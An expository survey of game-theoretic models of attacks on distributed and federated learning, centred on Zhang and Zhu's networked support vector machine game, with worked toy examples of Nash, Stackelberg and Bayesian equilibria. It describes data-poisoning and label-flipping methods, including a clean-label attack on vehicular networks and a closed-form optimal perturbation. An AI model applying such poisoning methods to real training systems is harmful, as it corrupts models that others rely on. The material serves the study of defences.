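# Game-theoretic models of adversarial distributed learning: Nash equilibria and resilient learning algorithms

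## Distributed learning, its attackers and the idea of equilibrium

Distributed learning is the training of one model by many machines, each using its own data. *Consensus-Based Distributed Support Vector Machines* (Forero, Cano and Giannakis, 2010) gives two examples: hospitals can build a diagnostic classifier without pooling patient records, and battery-powered sensors can learn to detect a pollutant without radioing every measurement to a central computer. Because the machines do not share their data, they have little means of checking each other's contributions, and an attacker who controls a few machines may be able to spoil the model for all of them.

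A game-theoretic model of this conflict has two players, a learner who wants to train an accurate model and an attacker who gains from spoiling or steering that model. Each player chooses with the other's choice in mind. They are at an equilibrium when neither can gain by changing only its own choice. Researchers who can compute the equilibrium can estimate how much damage to expect and design the learning algorithm accordingly.

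### Two ways of learning together

Each machine in the network is called a node, and in federated learning the nodes are clients of a central server. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual training cycle. The server sends every client the current parameters, which are the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Each client uses its own data to calculate how the parameters should change to reduce the error, and sends that update to the server. The server combines the updates, typically by averaging them, adjusts the parameters and starts the next round.

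The other common arrangement has no server. The nodes form a graph, in which a link connects two nodes that can communicate. Each node trains its own copy of the model on local data, sends the parameters to its neighbours and combines their parameters with its own.

Blanchard and colleagues prove that if the server takes a fixed weighted sum of the reports, such as an average, with no weight at zero, a single bad client can make the result equal any value it chooses. Suppose ten clients each report one number, the nine honest reports add up to 9, and the attacker wants the average to be −1. It reports −19. Blanchard and colleagues assume the attacker knows the other reports, which it needs to choose the exact result, but an attacker without this knowledge can still ruin the average by sending an enormous number.

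Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026) point out in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* that a false update which gets past the server reaches every client in a single round, whereas on a general graph it spreads more slowly, from neighbour to neighbour. If the graph is connected and the nodes keep averaging, the update eventually reaches every node. But training stops after a finite number of rounds, so the attacker's position in the graph matters.

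### The support vector machine, alone and in a network

The game-theoretic work on attacked networks developed around the support vector machine (SVM), a model that sorts examples into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. An example x is a list of numbers, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. The SVM computes w·x + b, where the weights w and the offset b are its parameters, and the sign of the result is the predicted class. With two measurements per patient, the points where w·x + b = 0 form a straight line between the classes.

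Usually many lines would separate the same training examples. The SVM takes the one with the widest empty strip around it. That strip is the margin, and since its width is 2/‖w‖, a wide margin means a small ‖w‖. Real classes overlap, so the machine also needs a penalty for examples that lie inside the strip or on the wrong side of the line. The standard penalty is the hinge loss, max{0, 1 − y(w·x + b)}, where y is the true label. An example well on its own side, with y(w·x + b) = 2, costs nothing. At 0.4 the prediction is right but too close to the line, and the loss is 0.6; at −1 the prediction is wrong and the loss is 2. Training means choosing w and b to

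minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σₙ max{0, 1 − yₙ(w·xₙ + b)},

where the constant C sets how heavily errors weigh against a wide margin. The solution depends only on the examples at the edge of the strip, inside it or beyond it, the support vectors. All the others could disappear without moving the line. An attacker who can place a few examples where they count therefore has a good deal of leverage.

Forero and colleagues spread this problem over a network of V nodes. Node v gets its own copy of the parameters, wᵥ and bᵥ, and the nodes jointly

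minimise ½ Σᵥ ‖wᵥ‖² + V·C Σᵥ Σₙ max{0, 1 − yᵥₙ(wᵥ·xᵥₙ + bᵥ)},

subject to wᵥ = wᵤ and bᵥ = bᵤ for every pair of neighbours v and u.

The equalities are the consensus constraints. They bind only neighbours, but a connected graph has a path between any two nodes, so if all neighbours agree, the whole network agrees. Once all the copies are equal, the whole expression is V times the original, which is why the factor V stands before the penalty. Forero and colleagues conclude that the network finds the same classifier as a single machine holding all the data. They solve the problem with ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, which breaks it into local problems. Neighbours exchange parameters but never training examples.

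This equivalence limits the damage from a crashed node but leaves the network exposed to a corrupted one. If a node crashes and the rest stay connected, the remaining nodes converge to the classifier for their own data, and the loss is modest. A corrupted node stays in the network, and its false examples enter the same sum as the other nodes' examples, on equal terms. The consensus constraints then force every honest node to adopt parameters that fit the false examples.

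### Corrupted data and corrupted messages

An attacker can interfere with a node's training data or with the messages it sends. In data poisoning, the attacker changes training examples or labels, and the affected node still follows the protocol, but on bad data. A Byzantine node may send any message. The term "Byzantine" comes from the study of failures in distributed computing. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) models a faulty machine as one that behaves "arbitrarily badly" and has complete knowledge of the system.

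A poisoned node seems to be a lesser threat than a Byzantine one, because its messages are still the output of an honest computation. An experiment by Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, supports this. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits on ten nodes, each holding examples of only one digit, and had one node reverse its labels, so that a digit b became 9 − b. Plain weighted averaging, which has no defense against arbitrary messages, held up on both networks they tried, and on one it beat five combining rules designed to resist attack. Such experiments leave open whether data poisoning is inherently weaker or researchers have only tried weak versions of it. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) argues that it is inherently weaker, deriving a tighter limit on the harm to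 performance on new data under poisoning than under Byzantine failures.

But this gap does not exist in every system. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) studies personalised federated learning, in which each participant ends up with its own model. It proves that an attacker there can reproduce the effect of any false update by supplying suitable false data, provided the system has a standard statistical guarantee of learning well from enough honest data. The two results concern different systems and can both be true. Together they suggest checking what limits the attacker's choice of data before assuming that an attacker who can change only data is less dangerous.

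### The vocabulary of games

A small invented example illustrates all the concepts. Hospitals A and B train a classifier together, and A holds more records. The attacker can corrupt the records of one hospital. The learner has time to inspect only one hospital's records before training, and an inspection finds and repairs any corruption. Each entry is the number of extra misclassified patients per hundred.

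| | Attacker corrupts A | Attacker corrupts B |
|---|---|---|
| Learner inspects A | 0 | 6 |
| Learner inspects B | 12 | 0 |

A *best response* is a player's best action given what the other player does. If the attacker corrupts A, the learner's best response is to inspect A. If the learner inspects A, the attacker's best response is to corrupt B. The learner should then inspect B, and the attacker should go back to corrupting A.

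A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. No pair of fixed actions in the table is an equilibrium, because one side can always gain by switching to another action.

A *mixed strategy* chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. If the learner inspects A with probability 2/3, the attacker causes 12 × 1/3 = 4 errors on average by corrupting A and 6 × 2/3 = 4 by corrupting B. If the attacker corrupts A with probability 1/3, the learner expects 4 errors wherever it looks. Neither can gain by switching, so these two mixed strategies form the Nash equilibrium. Dritsoula et al. (2017) note that most games in the earlier literature on intrusion detection and the allocation of defences have a unique equilibrium in mixed strategies.

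The game is *zero-sum* because the attacker's gain equals the learner's error. The Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game is a *saddle point*. Here, the attacker cannot raise the error above 4, and the learner cannot lower it below 4, unless the other also changes strategy.

So far neither player sees the other's choice in advance. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium* one player commits first, and the other sees the commitment and responds. If the learner must announce which hospital it will inspect, it should name A, which results in 6 errors, because naming B would result in 12. If it may announce the probabilities and keep its pick secret, the expected number of errors is again 4.

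### Where the approach came from

The first games of this kind had a single classifier and no network. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) starts from spam filters, which worked well until spammers learned to add innocent words to their messages. In its game, the filter loses utility when it measures a feature of a message or makes a mistake, and the spammer loses utility with every alteration. The spammer also will not disguise a message so heavily that it no longer sells the product.

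Dalvi and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists in a restricted version of the game, in which each disguise either costs one unit or is impossible. But computing equilibria in general looked intractable to them, and they called the assumption that the opponent plays optimally "highly unrealistic". So they studied only the spammer's best plan against an unsuspecting filter and the filter's best answer to that plan. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, describe a contest in which each side keeps revising its strategy in reply to the other. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, objected to Dalvi and colleagues' assumption that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and studied how an attacker might learn enough about it by probing.

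The next issue was who moves first. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) let the learner commit to a filter and the spammer react to it, reasoning that real spammers experiment with the filters they face. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) studied simultaneous moves and worked out when a unique Nash equilibrium exists, correcting a flawed proof from 2009. In all these spam games, the adversary alters the messages that the trained filter will receive but leaves the training data clean.

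In *Secure and Resilient Distributed Machine Learning Under Adversarial Environments* (2015), Rui Zhang and Quanyan Zhu of New York University combined this line of work with the consensus-based SVM of Forero and colleagues. They made two changes. First, their attacker corrupts training data, shifting examples within a fixed budget and incurring a penalty for each entry it alters. Second, it attacks some nodes of a network, and the consensus constraints spread the effect to the rest. Their longer treatment, *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Design Secure and Resilient Distributed Support Vector Machines* (2018), adds a proof that the learning algorithm converges and further experiments on the shape of the network. Zhang and Zhu assume that the attacker knows the learner's data, the algorithm and the graph, following the maxim in cryptography that the enemy knows the system.

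### What a game adds to a worst-case bound

A Byzantine guarantee allows corrupted nodes to do anything, so it holds even if the attacker's aims are unknown, but it is pessimistic. As Brückner and Scheffer observe, a fraudster wants profit, which is not the same as wanting the email provider's filter to fail as badly as possible, and a learner who prepares only for the greatest possible damage may give up accuracy unnecessarily.

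When attacks are costly, the predicted damage can be lower than the worst-case bound. In the two-hospital example, suppose that A's records are so well protected that corrupting them costs the attacker the equivalent of 13 errors, while corrupting B's costs 1. Attacking A is now a loss even if it succeeds completely, because success is worth only 12. The learner can therefore inspect B every time, which leaves the attacker no profitable move, and the predicted damage falls from 4 errors per hundred to none. The worst-case bound of 4 is still valid, but it allows for an attack that no attacker with these costs would mount. In Zhang and Zhu's 2015 simulations on spam data, raising the attacker's cost per altered entry far enough similarly returned the error rate to roughly its level without an attacker.

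A prediction of this kind is only as reliable as its assumptions about the attacker. Brückner and Scheffer warn that a learner may be ill-advised to play a Nash strategy if the adversary is irrational, if there is more than one equilibrium, or if the adversary can inspect the model before acting. In the zero-sum version of the hospital game, inspecting A two times in three holds the expected damage to 4 whatever the attacker does and whatever its reasons. But in the version with costs, a learner who always inspects B because it believes A is too expensive to attack suffers 12 errors per hundred if that belief is wrong.

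## Writing down the game and choosing its solution concept

To predict the outcome of an attack, a modeller must first specify who attacks, what the attacker can change, what it knows, what penalty it incurs for a change, what each side wants and who moves first. These choices can greatly affect the prediction. In a small game worked through below, changing only the order of moves reduces the defender's expected loss from 10/3 to zero. Zhang and Zhu specified all six for the networked support vector machine, so their game is the main example here.

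### The attacker's powers and their price

The game has two players, an attacker and a learner, however many machines each controls. The learner trains at all V nodes. The attacker controls Vₐ of them, and the other Vₗ are clean. Treating the corrupted nodes as a single player is the cautious choice because it assumes they coordinate perfectly. If there were several attackers with different aims, each would be a separate player, and a two-player equilibrium would not describe their behaviour.

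At a corrupted node the attacker replaces a training example x by x − δ. If x records a patient's age and blood pressure as (60, 140) and δ is (0, 15), the learner trains on (60, 125). The label stays as it was. Each example can have its own change, written δᵥₙ for example n at node v, and a budget Bᵥ limits the changes at each corrupted node:

Σₙ ‖δᵥₙ‖² ≤ Bᵥ.

Zhang and Zhu justify the limit by noting that a learner would notice very large changes. Because the limit applies to the sum of squared distances, it favours an attacker who makes small changes to many examples. With a budget of 25, the attacker can move one example by a distance of 5, or 25 examples by a distance of 1 each. Moving an example by a distance m in the worst direction changes its score w·x + b by m‖w‖. The single large move therefore adds at most 5‖w‖ to the hinge loss, while the 25 small moves add 25‖w‖ in total, provided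 those examples already incur some loss.

The cost of attacking has the opposite effect. The attacker incurs a cost Cₐ for every entry it alters, however large the alteration, so changing one measurement in each of 25 patients costs 25 times as much as changing one measurement in a single patient. The total cost is Cₐ‖δ‖₀, where ‖δ‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in δ. The attacker cannot exceed its budget for any gain, but it will incur this cost whenever the extra damage is worth more.

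The attacker here knows the whole system but cannot know the result of a random draw that the learner keeps secret. Farchi, Shehory and Barash (2019) base a defence on this in *Defending via strategic ML selection*. They sort the features of a data set into groups of interchangeable features. The learner trains on one feature from each group, the attacker corrupts one feature in each group, and the learner loses 1 for every corrupted feature it uses. With two groups of two features, a learner whose picks are predictable loses 2. If both sides pick at random, the learner's expected loss is 1, and neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

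The defence works only if the features in a group are interchangeable. Farchi and colleagues tested this on small pictures of clothing, dividing the 784 pixels into groups and drawing one pixel from each. With 250 to 300 groups, a support vector machine classified about 77 per cent of the pictures correctly, compared with 78.6 per cent when it used every pixel. Each group then holds about three pixels, so an attacker who corrupted one pixel per group would corrupt roughly a third of the pixels drawn.

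### What each side wants

Once the attacker has changed the data, the learner in Zhang and Zhu's game minimises

L = ½ Σᵥ ‖wᵥ‖² + VₗCₗ × (hinge losses at clean nodes) + VₐCₗ × (hinge losses at corrupted nodes, with x − δ in place of x),

subject to the usual consensus constraints, where Cₗ is the constant C of the ordinary support vector machine. The attacker maximises L minus its costs, subject to its budget.

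The learner in this game trains in the ordinary way. It fits the best support vector machine it can to its data, without discarding suspicious examples, and treats every node as reliable. The equilibrium therefore describes the result of ordinary training once the attacker has adapted to it.

The weights Vₗ and Vₐ are odd, though, because a learner could apply them only if it knew which nodes the attacker held. In a network of six nodes with one corrupted, they make an error at a clean node count five times as much as an error at the corrupted one, and with five corrupted nodes the ratio reverses. The original problem of Forero and colleagues gives every node's losses the same weight, V. When Zhang and Zhu later simplify the game, they return to V for the losses on the original data and keep Vₐ only on the term for the attack. Anyone reproducing their predictions has to decide which version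 to compute.

The attacker's stated aim is also different from its payoff. It is supposed to want the trained classifier to err on new data, but it maximises the learner's loss on the corrupted training data. This substitution is hard to avoid in a game where both sides choose at once and the learner's action is a set of parameters. When those parameters are held fixed, altering the training data has no effect on the next patient's diagnosis. An attacker whose payoff depended only on that diagnosis, minus a penalty for each alteration, would therefore alter nothing. To give such an attacker a reason to act, the modeller must let the learner's parameters respond to the corrupted data, either by letting the attacker move first or by making the learner's action a training rule.

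### Why the game is equivalent to a zero-sum one

The learner wants to make L small and the attacker wants to make L minus its costs large. Their payoffs add up to minus the attacker's costs, so the game is not zero-sum. Zhang and Zhu nevertheless treat it as one, and the argument is short. Write θ for all the learner's parameters, c(δ) for the attacker's costs, and

K(θ, δ) = L(θ, δ) − c(δ).

Suppose the learner compares two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, against the same attack. The cost c(δ) is the same in both cases and cancels:

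K(θ₁, δ) − K(θ₂, δ) = L(θ₁, δ) − L(θ₂, δ).

A learner who minimises K therefore makes the same choice as one who minimises L. The attacker was maximising K all along. Nor does either side's choice affect what the other may do, since the budget restricts only δ and the consensus constraints restrict only θ. Each player has the same best responses as before, so the zero-sum game with payoff K has exactly the same Nash equilibria. They are the saddle points (θ*, δ*), at which

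K(θ*, δ) ≤ K(θ*, δ*) ≤ K(θ, δ*)

for every permitted δ and θ.

By the same reasoning, another game has a zero-sum equivalent if the learner's loss minus the attacker's payoff is the sum of a term that depends only on the attacker's action and a term that depends only on the learner's. The difference can therefore include the attacker's expenses and the learner's, such as the price of inspecting records.

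An attacker who wants one particular error usually fails the test. Suppose the learner counts false alarms and missed diagnoses equally, while the attacker profits only from missed diagnoses. Subtracting the attacker's gain from the learner's loss leaves the number of false alarms, which depends on both players' choices. The zero-sum model can then predict the wrong attack. If one manipulation would cause eight false alarms and another would cause five missed diagnoses, the model predicts the first, but the attacker prefers the second. Zhang and Zhu leave attackers who target one class of examples to future work. An attacker who wants payment may also fail the test, since such an attacker may care little about the learner's loss.

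### Whether an equilibrium exists, and how many

Zhang and Zhu rely on the minimax theorem to guarantee that an equilibrium exists, since the equivalence does not. Roughly, the theorem requires that each player choose from a convex set (one that contains every point between any two of its points) and that K be bowl-shaped in the learner's action and dome-shaped in the attacker's. Their original payoff is not dome-shaped in the attacker's action, partly because the attacker's penalty is charged per altered entry, so it jumps as soon as the attacker changes anything.

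An invented case with one node and one example shows the consequence. The example is x = 1 with label +1, there is no offset b, and Cₗ is 2. The attacker can move x by at most 0.75 and pays 1 if it moves x at all. The learner chooses w to minimise

½w² + 2 max{0, 1 − w(1 − δ)}.

On clean data, the learner's best choice is w = 1. The attacker can then add 1.5 to the loss by moving x by 0.75, which is more than the penalty of 1 for that move, so it attacks. The learner's best response is w = 0.5, where the same move adds only 0.75 to the loss. This is less than the penalty, so the attacker stops. The learner then returns to w = 1 and the cycle repeats, so no pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium.

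If the attacker's penalty is instead proportional to the distance it moves x, at 4/3 per unit, the full move of 0.75 still carries a penalty of 1. The pair w = 2/3 and δ = 2/3 is then an equilibrium. When w = 2/3, each unit of movement adds 4/3 to both the loss and the penalty, so the attacker gains nothing by changing δ. And w = 2/3 is the learner's best response to δ = 2/3.

Zhang and Zhu make the same change, replacing the count of altered entries with the total size of the alterations, and prove that the resulting game has an equilibrium. Cₐ then becomes a penalty per unit of alteration instead of per altered entry. Shifting one measurement by 10,000 carries a penalty of Cₐ under the original rule and 10,000 × Cₐ under the new one.

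Their proof first requires another simplification, because the hinge loss is also convex in δ, where the proof needs concavity. They combine all the changes at a node into a single vector δᵥ, which enters the payoff only through the product wᵥ·δᵥ. This step assumes that every possible line misclassifies at least one example at the node. Otherwise, an attacker may have to use part of its budget before it does any harm. The score of an example with y(w·x + b) = 3 can fall by 2 before the example incurs any loss.

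Even with that assumption, the step seems to go wrong. Zhang and Zhu limit the combined vector by ‖δᵥ‖² ≤ Bᵥ, so it can do no more than a change to a single example. With a budget of 25, the simplified attack can add at most 5‖w‖ to the unweighted loss, while the original budget also allowed moving 25 examples by a distance of 1 each, which can add 25‖w‖. The simplified game can understate the attack by a factor of up to √N at a node with N examples, or about 6 at the nodes with 40 examples in some of their simulations. The gap is widest when the penalty on the number of altered entries is small, because a larger penalty discourages the attacker from spreading changes across many examples. The argument would hold if the budget limited the sum of the distances instead of the sum of their squares. As it stands, the existence proof covers a game with a weaker attacker than the one they first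 describe.

They also note that the equilibrium need not be unique. This matters little in a zero-sum game, because every equilibrium gives the same value of K, and combining the learner's strategy from one equilibrium with the attacker's strategy from another also gives an equilibrium. In Zhang and Zhu's simplified game, only the attack and the offset b can differ between equilibria. The learner's weights w are always the same, because the term ½‖w‖² allows only one minimizing w.

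Several equilibria are a more serious problem when interests are not opposed. Brückner and colleagues allow for this in their games between spam filters and spammers, where the two sides' costs are "not necessarily antagonistic". A toy game shows what can happen. The learner picks a number w between −1 and 1, the attacker picks a number δ in the same range, and their costs are

½w² − swδ for the learner and ½δ² − swδ for the attacker.

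If s = 2, each side wants to follow the other to an extreme, and there are three equilibria, with both sides at 0, both at 1 or both at −1. The learner's cost is −1.5 at either extreme equilibrium, but 2.5 if the two sides follow different ones and the learner plays 1 while the attacker plays −1. If s = ½, each side's penalty on its own extreme actions outweighs the pull of the other's choice, and the only equilibrium is at 0. If the pulls were opposed, as in a zero-sum game, 0 would be the only equilibrium however large s is.

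Brückner and colleagues establish when their prediction game has a unique equilibrium and derive two learning methods that find it, Nash logistic regression and the Nash support vector machine. If the game had several equilibria, a learner trained this way could not tell which one to prepare for.

### Flipped labels and attacks on the network

In *Security of Distributed Machine Learning*, Zhang and Zhu (2020) extend the framework to other attacks. In one variant, the attacker flips labels instead of altering measurements. It can flip up to Qᵥ labels at a corrupted node, and each flip costs VₐCₐ. Zhang and Zhu also multiply the cost of altered data by Vₐ, so when the attacker controls more than one node, a given Cₐ restrains it more than in their 2018 game.

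They also appeal to the minimax theorem for this variant, to argue that it makes no difference whether the learner or the attacker chooses first. The theorem does not apply directly, because a label is either flipped or not, and two isolated options do not form a convex set. The order matters even with a single example, x = 1, whose label the attacker can flip freely, with Cₗ = 1 and no offset. If the learner chooses first, the attacker sets the label against it, and the learner can do no better than w = 0, for a loss of 1. If the attacker chooses first, the learner fits whatever label it finds, and the loss is ½. This game therefore has no equilibrium in fixed actions.

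The algorithm Zhang and Zhu later use avoids the difficulty by allowing a label to be partly flipped, by any fraction from 0 to 1. In the example, a half-flipped label and w = 0 form an equilibrium with a loss of 1. Because the payoff changes in proportion to the fraction, the fraction can be read as a probability, so the attacker's equilibrium strategy is a mixed one that flips the label with probability 1/2. The computed loss is then an average over random flips, which may differ from the loss on any one corrupted data set.

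Zhang and Zhu also consider attacks on the test data, but regard them as weak against a distributed system, because clean nodes still predict correctly and a node with unusually many errors is easy to spot. They take attacks on the network itself more seriously. An attacker might capture a node, add a false node that sends altered parameters (a Sybil attack), or intercept and alter messages between two nodes (a man-in-the-middle attack).

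They do not solve a game for any of these. Their simulations add random noise to the parameters that nodes exchange, not noise chosen to suit an attacker's objective. An attacker who could choose the noise's direction would do at least as much harm as random noise of the same size, so the simulations give a lower bound on the danger. An equilibrium would describe what an optimising attacker can achieve.

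### To attack or not, to defend or not

A much smaller game is often enough. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) reduces the contest to two decisions. The vehicles exchange short safety messages about position and speed, and jointly train a classifier to tell genuine messages from falsified ones. At the vehicles it controls, the attacker overwrites the most informative features of genuine messages with extreme values typical of falsified ones. It keeps the label "genuine", so the classifier learns to accept falsified messages with those values. The defence looks for messages labelled genuine that resemble falsified ones, relabels the most suspicious and discards some of the others.

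This attacker wants one particular error, yet the game still has a zero-sum equivalent. Accuracy on unaltered messages hardly changed in the simulations, with or without the defence, so Sagduyu and colleagues leave it out of the payoffs. Both sides' payoffs then depend on the attack's success rate.

For illustration, let a successful attack be worth 10 if the defender does nothing and 4 if it defends. Attacking costs 5 and defending costs 2. (Sagduyu and colleagues measure success as a probability, so dividing everything by 10 gives numbers on their scale.)

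| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | Defender loses 6, attacker loses 1 | Defender loses 2, attacker gets 0 |
| Do not defend | Defender loses 10, attacker gains 5 | Defender loses 0, attacker gets 0 |

No pair of fixed actions is stable. If the system is undefended, the attacker gains by attacking, and the defender then does better to defend. Defence makes the attack unprofitable, so the attacker stays away, and the defender then gains 2 by dropping the defence.

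The equilibrium is therefore mixed, and each side's probabilities must leave the other indifferent. Defending reduces the damage of an attack by 6 and costs 2, so the defender is indifferent when attacks come with probability 2/6 = 1/3. If the defender defends with probability p, the attacker's expected payoff from attacking is 10 − 6p − 5, which is zero when p = 5/6. The defender's expected loss is 10 × 1/3 = 10/3 if it does nothing, and 4 × 1/3 + 2 = 10/3 if it defends.

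The defender's loss does not include the attacker's cost, so the attacker still attacks one time in three when that cost rises from 5 to 8. The defender now defends less often, only one time in three, and its expected loss stays at 10/3. Attacks stop and the loss falls to zero only when the attacker's cost reaches 10. Lowering the cost of defence or making it more effective reduces the frequency of attacks at once.

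Outside the mixed region, the game has equilibria in fixed actions. If attacking costs less than 4, the attacker gains even against a defended system, so the attacker attacks and the defender defends. If defending costs more than 6, the defender does not defend, and the attacker attacks if its own cost is below 10. Sagduyu and colleagues point out that the outcome changes sharply at these thresholds, so a small error in estimating a payoff near one of them can completely change the predicted behaviour.

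The game's simplicity limits it, because the number of compromised vehicles is fixed and "attack" means carrying out one particular manipulation. An attacker who knew the defence might design a manipulation to get past it, raising the 4 towards 10, but the game does not include that option.

### Who moves first, and against whom

The loss of 10/3 applies when neither side sees the other's choice before acting. This assumption suits cases where an attacker cannot observe whether a defence is in use. It can also suit cases where the two sides repeatedly adjust to each other, if their behaviour stabilises.

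A Stackelberg model fits better when one side can observe the other. Suppose the defender publishes how often it will defend and keeps to it. If it defends slightly more than five times in six, the attacker's expected payoff from attacking is negative, so the attacker stays away. The defender's only loss then comes from defending, about 2 × 5/6 = 5/3, which is half its loss at the Nash equilibrium. Raising the attacker's cost now helps the defender, because defending less often is then enough to deter attacks. If the defender has to announce a fixed choice, its best choice is to always defend, at a loss of 2.

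The defender does better still if the attacker moves first. If the defender can see whether an attack has taken place before deciding whether to defend, it will defend against every attack. The attacker knows this and never attacks, so the loss is zero. Data poisoning happens in this order, since the attacker must corrupt the data before training begins. But the defender benefits only if it can recognise the corruption, which a clean-label attack tries to prevent.

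These results also show that the zero-sum equivalence preserves the strategies at a Nash equilibrium but not the defender's loss, and that it is not a reliable guide to the benefit of moving first. In the zero-sum version of this game, the equilibrium probabilities are still 1/3 and 5/6, but the value of K is 5/3, which is the defender's loss of 10/3 minus the 5/3 that the attacker spends on average. Announcing the probabilities halves the defender's loss in the original game but has no benefit for the defender in the zero-sum version. The same caution applies to Zhang and Zhu's game, where K is also the learner's loss minus the attacker's expenses.

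A Bayesian model is appropriate when the defender does not know which type of attacker it faces but can assign a probability to each type. Suppose one attacker in four has a cost of 5, and the others have a cost of 12, which makes even an undefended attack unprofitable. The defender's best choice is to do nothing, because defending costs 2 and saves only 6 × 1/4 = 1.5 on average, even if every low-cost attacker attacks. The low-cost attackers therefore always attack, and the expected loss is 2.5. If half of all attackers have the low cost, the defender returns to defending five times in six and the low-cost attackers attack two times in three, which brings the overall frequency of attack back to 1/3. The defender's estimate of the mixture thus determines whether it defends at all. If it estimates the share of low-cost attackers at one in four when the true share is one in two, it will leave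 the system open and lose 5 on average.

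## Computing the equilibrium across a network

In the game on the networked support vector machine, every node has its own copy of the parameters and the attacker chooses a separate change for every example it controls. Finding the equilibrium therefore takes an algorithm, whereas a two-by-two game can be solved with a few lines of algebra. Zhang and Zhu's 2018 algorithm combines all the attacker's changes at a node into a single term, and the nodes then find the equilibrium by exchanging parameters with their neighbours.

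### Collecting the attack into one term

Their simplified game has the payoff

K′ = ½ Σᵥ ‖wᵥ‖² + V·Cₗ Σᵥ Σₙ max{0, 1 − yᵥₙ(wᵥ·xᵥₙ + bᵥ)} + Σ (VₐCₗ wᵥ·δᵥ − Cₐ‖δᵥ‖₁),

where the last sum runs over the attacked nodes only. The learner minimises K′ subject to the consensus constraints, and the attacker maximises it subject to ‖δᵥ‖² ≤ Bᵥ. The cost ‖δᵥ‖₁ adds up the sizes of the entries of δᵥ. It replaces the count of altered entries, which made the payoff jump.

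The first two terms are the ordinary training problem on clean data. The attack appears only in the last term, where it interacts with the weights only through the product wᵥ·δᵥ. This product is linear in either the weights or the attack when the other is fixed, so each side's problem is easy to solve given the other side's choice.

It is less obvious that one vector δᵥ can represent separate changes to dozens of examples. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) had proved the underlying result for a single machine in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*. Their adversary can move the examples by a total distance of at most c, and the learner minimises the worst hinge loss that can result. If the classifier misclassifies an example, any further drop in that example's score adds an equal amount to the loss, so moving it by c in the worst direction adds c‖w‖. Dividing c among several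 examples cannot add more, since moving any example by m adds at most m‖w‖. The worst-case loss is therefore exactly the ordinary hinge loss plus c‖w‖.

This penalty assumes a limit on the total distance the examples move. If each of m examples could move by c independently, the penalty could be m times as large, which Xu and colleagues consider far too conservative. Zhang and Zhu limit the sum of squares instead, so their simplified attack can be too weak.

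In their appendix, Zhang and Zhu also assume that the examples at each attacked node are not separable, meaning that no line classifies them all correctly. They don't state this condition in the proposition, and later describe the algorithm as needing no assumption about the data.

The omission can change the equilibrium. Suppose a network has one node with one example, x = 1 with label +1, no offset, Cₗ = 4 and an attacker who can move x by up to ½ at no cost. Without an attack, the learner's weight is 1. In the original game the equilibrium weight is 2, which is just large enough to avoid any loss when the attacker moves the example to ½, since its score is then 2 × ½ = 1. In the simplified game the attack adds 4 × ½ × w = 2w to the loss whatever the margin, and the equilibrium weight stays at 1.

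Separable data are common when each example has many measurements. Any 40 examples with 39 or more measurements can be separated whatever their labels, barring coincidences such as duplicates. In some of Zhang and Zhu's simulations, a node holds 40 pictures of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. If every pixel counts as a measurement, the condition almost certainly fails there. Xu and colleagues note that with separable data the penalty is only an upper bound on the harm. The squared budget causes an error in the opposite direction, so the simplified game may predict too much damage or too little.

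A later paper, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Multiclass Support Vector Machine* (2024), extends the link between an adversary and a penalty to more than two classes. Its adversary can change the whole distribution of the training data, within a limit ε on how much probability it moves and how far. Training against this adversary is again equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty with coefficient ε. The theorem assumes measurements can take any value, instead of assuming that the classes overlap.

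### The attacker's best response

Zhang and Zhu have each attacked node find its δᵥ with a numerical solver, but the answer has a closed form. Let a = VₐCₗwᵥ, so that aᵢ is the attacker's gain per unit of change in measurement i. The cost is Cₐ per unit. The attacker therefore leaves a measurement alone if |aᵢ| ≤ Cₐ, and otherwise nets |aᵢ| − Cₐ per unit by moving it in the right direction. Collect these net gains in a vector s with entries

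sᵢ = sign(aᵢ) · max{|aᵢ| − Cₐ, 0}.

The attacker now wants the δᵥ of length at most √Bᵥ that makes s·δᵥ largest. That vector points along s and uses the whole budget:

δᵥ = √Bᵥ · s/‖s‖, with a net gain of √Bᵥ · ‖s‖.

If every entry of s is zero, the attacker does best to leave the data alone.

Suppose a = (5, −4, 0.5), Cₐ = 1 and Bᵥ = 25. Then s = (4, −3, 0), which has length 5, so the best attack is δᵥ = (4, −3, 0). It adds 5 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 32 to the loss at a cost of 7, for a net gain of 25. Under the original rule, where the cost is 1 per altered measurement, the attacker would change the same two measurements for a net gain of about 30, so the new rule understates the attacker's gain in this example.

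Substituting the attacker's best response leaves an ordinary minimisation, whose solution gives the learner's equilibrium weights. Each attacked node adds the penalty √Bᵥ‖s‖ to the clean training problem. When the attack cost Cₐ is zero, this penalty is √Bᵥ·VₐCₗ‖wᵥ‖, which penalises the length of the weight vector, much like Xu and colleagues' result. When Cₐ is positive, small weights add nothing to the penalty. If no weight of the clean classifier exceeds Cₐ/(VₐCₗ) in size, the penalty at that classifier is zero, and it remains the equilibrium however large the attacker's budget is.

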